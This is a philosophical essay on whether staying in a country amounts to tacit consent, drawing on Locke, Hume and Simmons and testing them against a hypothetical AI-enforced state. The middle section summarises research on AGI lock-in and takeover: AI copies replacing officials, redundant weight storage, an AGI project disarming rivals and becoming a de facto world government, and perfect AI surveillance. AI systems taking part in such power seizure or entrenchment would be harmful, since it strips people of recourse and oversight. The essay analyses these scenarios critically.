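# Tacit Consent by Residence, Hume's Objection, and AI-Enforced Political Orders

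## What consent by staying means, and what an AI-enforced order is

Tacit consent by residence, which philosophers call the residence theory, is the idea that adults agree to a government's authority by continuing to live in its territory. It is one of the oldest explanations of why people have a moral duty to obey the law. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates declines to escape from prison partly because he thinks his long residence in Athens has committed him to its laws. John Locke gave the theory its best-known modern form in the seventeenth century. David Hume replied in the eighteenth that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not agree to obey the captain by failing to jump into the sea. Most political philosophers now side with Hume, although people still rely on Locke's reasoning when they tell critics of the government to leave if they dislike it.

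Both men had in mind states that people run. Suppose instead that a country of ten million has handed its policing, courts, tax collection and army to AI systems. Anyone may leave at any time without a permit, and each year one resident in a thousand does. A defender of this order argues that the 9,990,000 who remain have accepted its authority, because they could have left and they stayed. That figure records where people live. Whether it also shows that they have agreed to the order depends on what consent is and on why they stay.

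### Obligation, legitimacy and consent

A political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law of one's state because it is the law. People have reasons not to murder whether or not the law forbids it, and someone who pays a tax only to avoid the fine is being prudent, so neither case needs a political obligation to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) calls the duty "content-independent", meaning that the fact that the law requires an act gives a person a reason to do it, whatever the merits of the act. Weightier duties can still override it. Political obligation also differs from legal obligation, which is a matter of social fact. The subjects of a tyranny have a legal obligation to pay its taxes because its legal system requires them to, but they may have no moral duty to pay.

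Legitimacy is a government's moral right to rule, as distinct from its power to do so. Social scientists who follow Max Weber instead use the word for people's belief that their government has this right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the two senses. The distinction matters in the invented order because a good opinion survey could establish whether residents believe the order has a right to rule, but not whether it does.

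Some philosophers hold that a government can be legitimate, in the sense that it is permitted to issue commands, even if its citizens have no duty to follow them. Many people assume instead that subjects ought to obey any legitimate government. Consent does not guarantee legitimacy either. On a common reading of Locke himself, a government that suspends natural law (the moral rules he thought applied to people before any state existed) is illegitimate whatever its subjects have agreed to. So even if all 9,990,000 had consented, we would still need to ask how the order treats them.

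A person gives express consent by an act whose recognised purpose is to give it, such as taking an oath or signing a document. Naturalised citizens often do this, but most people born in a country never do. Tacit consent is also real consent. It differs only in that a person gives it through conduct or inaction that does not normally have that purpose but does in the context. For example, if the chair of a committee announces that the accounts will be approved unless somebody objects by noon, and nobody does, the members have approved the accounts by staying silent, even though silence does not normally count as approval.

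The committee has a context that makes silence a sign of consent, and residents may lack one. Consent theorists usually state three conditions: the person means to consent (intention), knows or should know that the act gives consent (knowledge), and acts voluntarily (liberty). In *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, George Klosko insists that people must give tacit consent knowingly and voluntarily, just as with express consent, and he thinks they meet such conditions only in unusual cases.

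The intention condition is the most contested of the three. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected to it with the case of a park where a notice says that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. People enter to enjoy the park, and hardly anyone enters *in order to* take on an obligation. Raz's own definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, therefore requires a belief rather than an aim. A person consents by any action or omission that she believes will change someone else's rights or duties, will do so because she acts in that belief, and will be understood that way by observers. This is easier to satisfy, but still demanding for the residents in the example. Someone who has lived in the same street for forty years and has never thought that staying there affects the government's rights does not consent by Raz's test.

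Residence is only one kind of conduct that might count as tacit consent. Peter Steinberger has proposed a list of ordinary dealings with the state, including calling the fire department, using a public library and sending children to a public school. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Steinberger's list would have an odd result in an order that supplied nearly everything its residents used, because they would consent several times almost every day.

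Exit means leaving both the territory and the authority of an order, so moving between two of its cities is not exit. The exit rate is the share of residents who leave in a given period (0.1 per cent a year in the example). Exit cost is everything a person loses or risks by leaving, including money, relationships, safety and whatever the order provides. An open border means only that the order permits exit. The exit cost may still be anything from trivial to ruinous, and it may differ greatly between residents.

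### Obedience, satisfaction and hypothetical consent

Obedience is easily mistaken for consent because the two often look the same from outside. Thomas Hobbes came close to equating them. He held that people who go about their business with a conqueror's permission have thereby consented to obey him. Few philosophers now accept that an agreement made under threat of violence creates a moral duty to obey, though it plainly creates a prudential reason to do so. A population can keep every law out of fear, habit or convenience, and in a political order with very effective policing, high compliance would be even weaker evidence of consent than it is now.

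Satisfaction is harder to separate from consent, partly because English uses "consent" for both. A. John Simmons, an influential critic of consent theories, distinguished the act of consenting from an attitude of approval. The summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* gives the example of a person who dislikes a group's decision but still consents to it, going along because she would be embarrassed to be the only dissenter. The reverse is at least as common, since people approve of many arrangements, including foreign governments, without having agreed to them. Simmons concluded that the attitude has no bearing on political obligation. Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, disagrees about legitimacy, arguing that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to coerce them. But Song presents affirmation as an alternative to consent, so a defender of the invented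 order who relies on it is no longer claiming that the residents agreed.

Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give if asked. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A man who would have sold his house for a certain price is not bound to sell it if nobody made the offer. Philosophers who still use the idea tend to use it for a different purpose. Cynthia Stark, in a 2000 paper whose abstract is on PhilArchive, argues that hypothetical consent cannot produce political obligation but can produce legitimacy, because it bears on whether people have good reason to accept an arrangement. David Estlund goes further with his theory of normative consent. He argues that if it would be wrong for a person to refuse a government's authority, the refusal is void, as consent to slavery is void, and the person has a duty to obey. Critics doubt that this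 is a form of consent, because the duty has so little connection to anyone's will. Neither Stark's argument nor Estlund's depends on how many people leave or whether the border is open.

### Enforcement without people who can refuse

Every ruler so far has depended on other people, such as soldiers to hold the border, officials to assess taxes and workers to keep the power on. These people can refuse, desert or strike, which has given subjects some leverage over governments that never asked for their consent. In an AI-enforced order, AI systems rather than people who could refuse would carry out and protect most of the rules. A state that uses AI to find suspects but relies on human police to arrest them doesn't qualify, because people still do the enforcing. No AI-enforced order exists, so any claim about one is conditional.

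The argument that such an order is possible rests mostly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. In the earlier statement of this argument, *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of values far into the future, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years or more.

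The philosopher William MacAskill retells their argument as a procedure in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The rulers write a constitution, as complex as they like, and train an AGI to understand it, with the goal of enforcing it. They then give the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country outright, or the rulers might design every military and police system to obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal systems, and refer disputes to the AGI. They store copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves, in several places so no single attack can destroy it. Since AI systems that keep learning may drift from their original goals, the rulers also reload the first version from time to time and use it to check the others.

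Rebellion from within has ended many regimes, but a ruler who replaced officials and soldiers with AI copies of himself would remove the people best placed to rebel. In MacAskill's example, if Stalin had been able to train an AI to closely imitate his personality in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself that would not age.

MacAskill's main example is a global hegemon, a single power or alliance that dominates the world. A worldwide order would have no exit rate, because people would have nowhere else to go. But he adds that an individual country could set up the same system at home, and the invented order, with its open border, is an example of this.

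Forethought's short note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) describes one route to the worldwide version. Whoever first builds AGI must decide whom it will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to systems far beyond human ability (an "intelligence explosion"), the project could gain enough of an advantage to dominate every other actor. According to the note, this might involve automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, raising an army very rapidly, disarming other powers without bloodshed, and preventing rivals from building equivalent systems. The project would then be a world government in fact, whatever its founders had intended, and would hand power back only if it chose to.

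The kind of organisation matters to this argument. A private company is the least likely to end up governing, because its own state starts with far more force and can take it over. Other countries could check a single government's project by threatening war or withholding parts needed for chip-making. A consortium of governments would be harder to check, since it could include the whole chip supply chain. The note recommends giving countries outside the project credible assurances that it will not violate their sovereignty. If such assurances held, people who wanted to leave would still have other states to go to.

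Forethought's note is work in progress from a line of research that its author does not plan to continue, and it describes its policy conclusions as weakly held. It also lists other possible outcomes, including bottlenecks in AI progress, competitors catching up and existing governments coping. MacAskill is "not confident" that the events he describes will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to plan for.

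Several of the underlying assumptions are disputed. One, made in Forethought's January note, is that alignment is achievable, meaning that AI systems can be made to reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. If it is not, rulers who rely on AI enforcement would still risk refusal, because the systems might pursue goals of their own. Another assumption is that an intelligence explosion would be fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. According to the note, nobody knows whether it would be, but present evidence cannot rule it out.

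Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, stress the lag between what an AI system can do in a test and what an institution does with it. In one case they describe, a government used a model to detect fraudulent firms. The model identified firms that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but tax officials still had to act on the results, and they did so slowly and inconsistently because their department had no clear procedure. Bullock and colleagues also think AGI could weaken states as easily as strengthen them. It might produce a "despotic Leviathan" with vast powers of surveillance, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority to private groups with their own AGI.

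Much of this disagreement is about scale and duration. The question about consent arises even if the hypothetical order covers only one territory, as long as it has a border and enforcers that do not refuse orders. It does not depend on the boldest forecasts, in which such an order covers the world or lasts a million years. Of the disputed assumptions, it requires only reliable alignment and the replacement of officials.

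### Four explanations of a low exit rate

At least four things could keep the exit rate at one in a thousand. The first is consent, where residents understand that staying counts as agreement, have a real choice, and stay on those terms. The second is difficult departure, where residents would like to leave but would lose too much in money, family ties or safety. The third is dependence, where residents need the order for things, such as medical treatment or an income, that they cannot get outside it or without it. The fourth is engineered contentment, where the order has made residents satisfied by shaping their beliefs or desires rather than by giving them good reasons. MacAskill expects something close to this in a dictatorship after AGI. He thinks the population would probably endorse the regime because its rulers had designed them to.

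These explanations can apply to different residents of one country, and several can apply to the same person. A woman who relies on the order's doctors might also dread leaving her parents, and might never have heard a serious case against the government. In the exit statistics, she would look the same as a neighbour who had weighed the order's claims and accepted them.

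## How Locke derives consent from residence

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates explains his refusal to escape by imagining a speech from the laws of Athens. According to the speech, any Athenian who has come of age and seen the ways of the city may take his goods and move to a colony or another city. If he stays, he has made an "implied contract" to do as the laws command. Socrates had seventy years to think about it, and he was not rushed, forced or deceived. He often praised the governments of Sparta and Crete but never moved to either, and apart from military service he left Athens only once, for the games at the Isthmus.

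Residence is only one of the speech's three grounds for obedience. The others are that the laws are like parents to Socrates and that they educated him. The speech also shifts from whether he agreed to whether he was satisfied, treating his having children in Athens as proof that he liked the city. Still, it describes a situation in which staying might count as agreeing. Athenians know about the offer, have time to observe the city first, may keep their property if they leave, and have somewhere else to go. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, finds this much more plausible than Locke's version, which has no such moment of choice.

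### Why Locke needed tacit consent

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke starts from the premise that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent. A state begins when a group of people all agree to form one community. After that, the majority's decisions bind everyone who joined.

One objection is that everybody alive was born under some government and so was never free to agree to one. Locke replies that no one is born a subject. A man's promises bind him but not his children, because a grown son is as free as his father was. Locke also appeals to how governments behave, using the example of a child born in France to English parents. He says the child is not a subject of the king of England, since he needs permission to enjoy an English subject's privileges. Nor is he a subject of the king of France,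 since his father may take him away and bring him up as he pleases. Locke concludes that a child belongs to no state until he is old enough to choose one. This second argument no longer works because modern nationality law makes most children citizens at birth, but the first does not depend on nationality law.

If each adult must consent for himself, and hardly anyone ever swears allegiance, it seems to follow that almost nobody has a political obligation. On Simmons's reading of the consent theorists, a majority vote would not solve this problem, because majority decisions bind only the people who first agreed to unite, and later generations must each consent personally. Locke answers this problem with tacit consent. He maintains that people born under a government do consent to it, but "separately in their turns", as each comes of age, so nobody notices and people conclude that they are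 subjects by nature.

Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, describes the general strategy as weakening the conditions of consent until they fit what most people already do. Simmons points out that if living in a state is enough for consent, then every resident of every state has consented, and the argument seems to make all governments legitimate, when Locke wanted to defend only some.

### From the farm to the highway

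In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke begins with land. He argues that a man who joins a state also brings his land under its jurisdiction, because it would be contradictory to join a society to secure and regulate property while exempting one's own property from its laws. The land stays under that jurisdiction when it changes hands, so a son who wants his father's farm must take it on his father's terms, which include submitting to the government.

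This looks quite like an ordinary bargain, because the son does something identifiable at a particular time and could refuse the farm. But most people inherit no farm, and in section 119 Locke extends the reasoning to them. He argues that anyone who possesses or enjoys any part of a government's territory gives tacit consent, and must obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. His examples include owning land, taking a lodging for a week and "barely travelling freely on the highway". He concludes that the consent reaches "as far as the very being of any one within the territories".

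Once Locke counts mere presence in a territory as consent, consent no longer requires a person to accept land in exchange for obedience. A labourer born in a rented room has accepted no estate, yet he could avoid consenting only by being outside the territory.

Simmons thinks Locke has confused two kinds of act. One is a sign of consent, which in its context expresses an intention to consent. The other may bind a person as if he had consented, although he hasn't. Someone who joins a baseball game, for example, may have to accept the umpire's decisions without ever having agreed to do so. If using the roads and enjoying police protection creates a duty to obey, Simmons argues, the duty comes from fairness or gratitude. A defender of the AI-enforced order could make that argument, but it would depend on what residents had received from the order, and the exit rate would no longer support it.

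Since tacit consent comes from enjoying the territory, it ends when the enjoyment ends. An owner who sells or gives away his land may join another state or help found one on unoccupied land. But anyone who has consented by express declaration remains a subject for life, unless the government collapses or formally expels him.

A political order that relies on its open border to show consent could get much better evidence by asking every resident to swear an oath. But on Locke's terms, those who swore could no longer free themselves by emigrating, so leaving would, oddly, release only the people whose consent was in doubt.

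For Locke, tacit consent does not make a person a member of a society. In section 122 he says that obeying a country's laws, living there quietly and enjoying its protection are not enough. Foreigners may spend their whole lives under a government and have a duty in conscience to obey it without becoming members. He compares them to a man who stays for a while with another family and must follow the rules of the house without becoming subject to its head for good. Only an "express promise and compact" makes someone a member.

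This is hard to reconcile with Locke's earlier remark that a son becomes a member by taking over his father's land. If we follow the stricter passage, most people born in a country are in much the same position as long-staying foreigners. The 9,990,000 who remain in the invented order would owe it obedience while they lived there, but staying would not make them members.

### Rulers whom residence does not authorise

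Locke did not think that people owe obedience to every government they live under. He held that absolute monarchy is "inconsistent with civil society", because the purpose of civil society is to provide a judge to whom anyone can appeal. An absolute prince holds all legislative and executive power, so no impartial judge can hear a complaint against him. The prince and his subjects are therefore still in the state of nature, Locke's term for the condition of people with no common authority over them.

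Courts that settle disputes between subjects do not protect them from their ruler. Locke observes that any owner will stop his working animals from hurting one another, because he profits from their labour. He compares people who want protection from their neighbours but not from their ruler to people who guard against polecats and foxes but leave themselves exposed to lions.

Locke also holds that a promise made at sword point does not bind, just as a traveller who hands his purse to an armed thief does not make the thief its owner. A conqueror, he argues, has no lawful authority over the children of the conquered "whilst force, and not choice, compels them to submission".

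In section 192, Locke applies this to descendants of a conquered people, who may have lived under the conqueror's government all their lives. He says we can never suppose that they have consented until they are fully free to choose their government and governors, or at least have standing laws to which they or their representatives have freely agreed. They must also have property that nobody can take without their consent. His example is the Greek Christians, who had stayed under Turkish rule for generations. He thought they could justly throw off that rule whenever they had the opportunity.

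In the same pages, Locke says that a person who rejects a lawful government founded with his ancestors' consent must give up the property he inherited under it. But if conquerors imposed the government by force, the inhabitants keep their right to the land even though they do not consent. So only a government that already has a right to rule can fairly tell people to leave if they dislike it. If a government lacks that right, people's decision to stay does not create it.

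It is not obvious how these limits fit with section 119, where merely being in the territory counts as consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded that consent plays little part in Locke's theory, and that the quality of the government is what obliges people to obey. Simmons disagrees. If I promise to help a friend commit murder, I am not bound, but if I promise him half my income, I am. The second promise binds me because I made it, not because giving away money is good, and the wickedness of murder prevents the first from binding me. In Simmons's reading, residents of a tyranny do consent, but their consent creates no obligation.

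That reading keeps Locke consistent in most places, but he seems to go further in section 192, where he denies that people ruled by force have consented at all. The difference matters little for the inference from a low exit rate, because either way a tyranny gains no right to people's obedience from the fact that they stay.

### What an AI-enforced order would have to offer

On Locke's terms, whether people had a duty to obey an AI-enforced order would depend largely on how it began. If an elected legislature had lawfully automated the police and courts, the rulers could claim to be continuing the old government. If the people who controlled the AI systems had seized power, they would be usurpers, whom Locke defines as people who gain power in a way the laws do not prescribe. Even if they kept the old constitution and ceremonies, they would have no right to obedience until the people "are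 both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented".

Residents would also need a way to appeal against their rulers. AI judges might settle every dispute between neighbours quickly, cheaply and fairly, but the order would still resemble an absolute monarchy if no resident could win a case against the people who command those judges. In the procedure MacAskill describes, an AGI interprets the constitution and settles disputes about it. This might meet Locke's requirement if the AGI could rule against its own controllers and enforce the ruling. If the AGI itself governed, residents would need some other judge with authority over it.

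Locke also says that people could not feel safe until they had placed the legislature in a collective body, such as a senate or parliament, so that everyone was subject to laws he had helped to make. Later generations would have no comparable part in making the law if the founders wrote a constitution once and AI systems then protected it against any amendment. A defender of such an order might reply that Locke lets a founding agreement apply to heirs who accept land under it. But that argument works only if the founders really did agree and their heirs can safely own property and sell it if they want to leave.

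Locke thought that people under a ruler who met none of these conditions had the right to overthrow him when they got the chance. AI enforcers that never refused orders might prevent that chance from ever coming. If so, the residents would keep their right to resist but be unable to use it, and even centuries without a revolt would not strengthen the rulers' claim to govern.

### When silence counts as consent

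A political order could meet all of Locke's demands even if some residents had never agreed to it. We can use the liberty, knowledge and intention conditions to test whether they have. *Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) states the knowledge and intention conditions more exactly. The person must know that she is consenting and, at least in general terms, what she is consenting to. She must also intend either to consent or to communicate consent.

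Critics of the residence theory argue that most residents fail all three conditions, because they do not mean anything by staying where they grew up, do not realise that it might count as agreement, and face serious obstacles to leaving. Puryear, one of the theory's few recent defenders, rejects the intention condition, relaxes the knowledge condition to cover what a person should have known, and argues that most residents of liberal democracies satisfy the liberty condition because they want to stay.

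Locke's account meets some of these conditions better than others. He insists on liberty when he discusses conquest. But his claim that people consent without noticing conflicts with the knowledge condition as stated above, and Simmons calls the idea that someone could give binding consent unintentionally "a patent absurdity".

Puryear also distinguishes consenting, which gives the state authority to act towards a person in certain ways, from promising, which creates a duty to obey. He thinks that residence counts as both, but one can occur without the other. A resident might permit the order's machines to search her at the border without promising to keep all its laws.

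Simmons has an example much like the committee that approved its accounts by staying silent. A company chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance is compulsory. He asks, "Any objections?" and nobody speaks. The members have thereby given him a right to move the meeting, which he did not have before, and have taken on a duty to attend. Their silence has this effect because the situation meets five conditions:

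1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Conditions 1 to 3 exclude people who stay silent because they have misunderstood something, and conditions 4 and 5 exclude those who stay silent because they are unable or afraid to object. Simmons allows us to say either that a frightened person has not consented or that her consent does not bind her, because she acquires no obligation in either case.

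On Simmons's account, most people do not consent to a government by living under it, because the choice has to be put to them clearly. No official asks them, at eighteen or any other age, whether they accept the government, so they are not answering a question by staying. Puryear thinks they should be able to work out what staying means without being asked.

Under Locke's theory, people also have no period for objecting. Socrates had something like one, since the offer in *Crito* is open to Athenians who have grown up and seen how the city works. But if using the highway gives consent, then a woman who rejects the government and drives to the border consents to it all the way there. She has no time inside the territory to decide before she counts as consenting.

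A deadline for objecting is missing for the same reason. A man who plans to emigrate next spring has not objected yet, but he has not decided to accept the government either. Seventy years may have been long enough to show what Socrates meant by staying, but the Laws' speech in the *Crito* does not indicate whether one year would have been enough.

A government could fix all three of these faults. The political theorist Joseph Tussman argued that residence would be a sign of consent if people knew what remaining meant and had a genuine alternative. An AI-enforced order might be unusually good at meeting these conditions. It could send every resident a plain explanation of what remaining means at age eighteen, answer questions in any language, allow a year to decide and record the date the offer closed.

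It is less clear whether objecting would be easy enough. Simmons imagines a board whose members can dissent only by performing a perfect back handspring, and says their silence would not show consent. Emigrating is usually much harder than raising a hand. He allows that a state could help, especially by assisting poor and oppressed residents, who may have the most reason to leave but be the least able to. The invented order could pay for everyone's travel.

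The main obstacle to treating residence as tacit consent is the consequences of objecting. Minor consequences do not matter, so a board member who keeps quiet because he is nervous, or because he fears that the chairman won't give him a lift to the station, has still consented. But Simmons thinks that silence would not count if members could dissent only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits. This is his closest parallel to emigration, because members would have to give up their whole place in the organisation to reject one proposal.

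Tussman answered that an unpleasant alternative does not make a deliberate choice involuntary. Simmons replies that staying might well be voluntary in that sense and still not be a sign of consent, because most people value their home, family and friends above everything else and cannot take these with them. He says that emigration may routinely be bad enough to fail the fifth condition, and challenges consent theorists to show otherwise, but he does not claim to have proved that no procedure could work. In the invented order, a resident could receive a clear explanation, a year to decide and a free ticket, and still lose daily contact with her parents if she said no.

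## Hume's objections to consent by residence

David Hume published *Of the Original Contract* in 1748, nearly sixty years after Locke's *Second Treatise*. Britain's Tories traced government to God, which made resistance close to sacrilege, while the Whigs traced it to a contract in which the people had kept a right to resist. Hume sees some truth in both theories. He accepts that the first governments began by consent, because men are roughly equal in strength and no chieftain could have subdued a multitude alone (paragraph 4). He also calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation a government can have (20). But he argues that hardly any government has it. Almost all of them began in conquest or usurpation, and even in the Revolution of 1688, by his count, a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million (15).

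A follower of Locke could accept all this history and reply that people alive today give their own consent by staying. Hume answers that reply with several separate arguments in paragraphs 22 to 29, though readers tend to remember only the one about the sleeping man on the ship. An AI-enforced order could answer some of these arguments much more easily than others.

### Believing that one has a choice

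In paragraph 23, Hume says that staying can amount to tacit consent only where a person "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government think instead that they owe it allegiance (his word for political obligation) because they were born there, much as they think they owe respect to their parents. He says it would be absurd to infer a choice from the conduct of people who deny that they have one. The only ancient text he could find that bases obedience on a promise was Plato's *Crito* (47).

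Hume had made the same point at greater length in *Of the source of allegiance*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argues there that even a tacit promise requires an act of will, which nobody can perform without noticing. If you asked most of the nation whether they had ever consented to their rulers, he says, they would think the question very strange and reply that they were born to obey. His argument contradicts Locke's claim that people consent one by one without anybody noticing.

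Hume adds an example from criminal law. Suppose a young man's first act as an adult is to take up arms against the king. He could not bind himself as a child, and as an adult he has only rebelled, so on the residence theory he has broken no promise. The law ought then to allow new adults an interval in which they could be presumed to consent. Instead it punishes treason from the same age as any other crime. Simmons identified the same missing period for objecting in Locke's theory more than two centuries later.

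Hume doubts that governments could ever offer each generation a choice of constitution. If one generation died all at once and another replaced it, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, the newcomers might agree on a government of their own (28). But people are born and die every hour, so he thinks newcomers must conform to the existing constitution to keep government stable.

The argument in paragraph 23 depends on a factual claim about what people believe, and that claim may be out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people who now think they have a duty to obey the law probably think it comes from their consent. An AI-enforced order could also make the belief nearly universal by explaining to everyone what staying means. But the belief would also have to be true. If the order taxes and polices a resident the same way whether or not she accepts its authority,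 the matter depends on her choice only in that she may leave.

### The peasant and the sleeping passenger

Paragraph 24 is about whether people really can leave. Hume asks whether a poor peasant or artisan has a free choice to emigrate when he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. We might as well claim, he says, that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, although others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. Set out in steps, the argument is:

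1. Staying in a country shows consent to its government only if the person is free to leave.
2. A person is not free to leave if he would lose his means of living by going.
3. The peasant would lose his, because he has no savings and could not easily earn a living abroad.
4. So the peasant's staying does not show that he consents.

This argument applies even to a good government. The captain may be kind and competent, may have had no part in bringing the man aboard, and is not responsible for the sea that makes leaving fatal. The comparison exaggerates, since emigration would ruin the peasant rather than kill him. How hard leaving must be before staying no longer counts as consent is a separate question.

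Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024), a teaching handout, compares Hume's ship example with a passage from the *Treatise* that seems to count against it. Hume says there that a dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a reasonable fee has to pay it, even though his position is not so different from that of a man who promises money to a robber. If desperate need does not cancel the promise to the surgeon, it is unclear why it should cancel the peasant's consent.

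One answer is that the wounded man made an explicit promise. His need explains why he made it, but nobody has to guess whether he did. The peasant has said nothing, so the residence theorist must infer his agreement from his staying. Since he would have stayed whether he accepted the government or hated it, his staying is no evidence either way. On this reading, the argument is about what staying can show. It is harder to refute because it does not need the much broader claim that consent given out of necessity never binds.

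Hume's argument in paragraph 25 is less persuasive. He points out that some rulers have forbidden their subjects to leave. Under the emperor Tiberius it was a crime for a Roman knight to try to flee to the Parthians, and the old rulers of Muscovy punished all foreign travel with death. Hume thinks a prince who saw his country emptying would be wise to close the border, and that his subjects would still owe him allegiance even though they could no longer choose to leave. He infers that their allegiance never depended on choice. (He adds that a prince goes on claiming even those who have left to settle empty land.) But a consent theorist can deny that people owe obedience to a ruler who locks them in, and Locke's insistence on liberty seems to commit him to denying it. Rulers who appeal to their open border can still be asked whether they would release everyone from the duty to obey if they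 closed it. If they wouldn't, they are relying on something other than consent.

Hume allows one exception. A foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its prince, government and laws gives the "truest tacit consent" (27). This settler knows that the choice is his, has lived elsewhere, and takes a definite step. Yet Hume observes that governments count on his allegiance less than on that of people born there. If consent were the source of the duty of allegiance, we should expect the opposite.

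### The usurper whom nobody opposes

The example in paragraph 29 gets less attention than the ship. A usurper banishes the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years. He keeps such exact discipline among his troops and garrisons that nobody ever rebels or even murmurs. Hume asks whether people who "in their hearts abhor his treason" have tacitly consented to his authority merely because they live under it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

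1. The usurper's subjects live under his rule without protest.
2. They do so from necessity, because his troops would crush any resistance.
3. They privately abhor what he has done.
4. People who abhor a ruler and submit to him from necessity have not consented to his rule.
5. So living quietly under a ruler does not show consent to him.

The prince then returns with a foreign army, and the people receive him with joy. They go on living in the same towns and obeying the laws, as they did under the usurper. If their residence shows that they consent to the prince, it must also show that they consented to the usurper. People behave this way under rulers they welcome and rulers they hate, so we cannot infer from their conduct which kind they have. In Hume's view, their joy doesn't make the prince their ruler either, because they rejoice only because they already believe he is.

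People might come to accept a usurpation that lasted longer. Hume says that they at first obey a new government out of fear, while the prince watches for any sign of revolt (22). Over time they get used to it, and come to regard the ruling family as lawful princes rather than conquerors. They then "willingly consent", but only because they think long possession has given the prince a right to rule that does not depend on their choice. Their acceptance is real, but it can't be what gave him that right, because it follows from their belief that he already has it.

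Hume's usurper example fits an AI-enforced order better than his peasant example does. A rich and capable order could remove most of the peasant's difficulties by teaching him a language, paying his fare and giving him money to start again. The peasant example also covers only the poor, while the usurper example applies even to subjects who are rich and well educated.

AI enforcement might achieve the discipline Hume imagines. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a possible regime of "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents discover and punish even the most minor offences. People now have some room to disobey unjust laws because governments detect only part of what happens. Under perfect enforcement they could lose that room, especially if AI agents policed their online conversations. Such policing would probably produce a decade without complaint, whatever people thought.

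The greatest difference is in the garrisons. Hume says that the men who carry out a usurpation may themselves want the usurper to fall, and that their ignorance of one another's intentions "is the sole cause of his security" (9). In *Of the First Principles of Government* he argues more generally that rulers must depend on opinion, because the governed outnumber them and so always have force on their side. A sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the point to modern totalitarian states, which still need people to staff their security forces.

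When a human usurper lasts for ten years, we can infer that his soldiers either think his rule rightful or useful, or don't know how many of their comrades disagree. We couldn't infer even that from the survival of an AI-enforced order. Hume's principle that government rests on opinion would no longer hold, because the rulers' force would depend on nobody's opinion but their own.

The usurper example is an imperfect fit. If an order began lawfully and most of its residents are glad of it, nobody has usurped power and the third premise is false. Hume also stipulates what his subjects privately feel. An observer of a silent population doesn't know what its members feel, and should conclude only that their silence is not evidence of consent, though they may still consent. Hume's subjects also live under the usurper "from necessity", unlike a resident who could leave easily and safely. The example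 therefore refutes the inference from silence by itself, but refuting the inference from staying also requires some version of the peasant's difficulty in leaving.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by arguing that we may reasonably presume residents have tacitly consented unless evidence shows otherwise. That seems workable where people can protest, since dissenters can supply the evidence themselves. If enforcement were as exact as that of Hume's usurper, the presumption would stand because nobody had been able to challenge it.

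### Whether residents should know what staying means

Modern defenders of the residence theory have focused on the argument in paragraph 23. As Puryear reports, Harry Beran argued in 1977 that adults in states with universal education know that by remaining when they come of age they accept full membership of the state. They also know that people who freely accept membership of an association with rules must obey the rules, and that the state is such an association. Beran concluded that by remaining they take on a duty to obey. Many people never draw this conclusion, but Beran thought their ignorance might well be negligent, because new adults ought to consider what their new status means morally.

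Simmons accepted that people can bind themselves through negligent ignorance, but he denied that ordinary residents do. In his example, a man orders a meal without realising that restaurants expect payment. If his ignorance is excusable, he owes nothing, but if he should have known, he has bound himself to pay. Ordinary residents don't behave as if coming of age were a sharp break at which they joined an association, and Simmons thought it "ridiculous" to call them negligent for failing to see it that way.

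Puryear agrees with Simmons that people may not know the first of Beran's three claims, but thinks they could work it out. Educated adults understand that when they travel abroad they submit to the local government, and that they can't escape punishment by pleading that they are visitors. If they accept that a person consents to a government's authority by willingly entering its territory, he says, it would be irrational to deny that she also consents by willingly staying.

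This argument is weak because travellers can know that foreign laws apply to them without thinking that the laws apply because they have consented. They may think instead that every government has authority over whoever is in its territory, which is close to what Hume's contemporaries thought about their own governments. Travellers have also chosen to enter the country, as lifelong residents have not, and this is why Hume's one good case of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country. Puryear himself says that political philosophers have almost universally abandoned theories based on actual consent. If most specialists would agree with a resident that she has not consented, it is hard to call her ignorance inexcusable.

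Puryear's argument against the intention condition is stronger. When he visited Barbados, a sign outside the port terminal said that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to screening or inspection. He read and understood it, then went in only because he wanted to reach the streets of Bridgetown. He did not intend to consent to a search, but it would have been absurd for him to object to one for that reason. He thinks he would have had a valid complaint if there had been no sign and no other way for him to know the rule.

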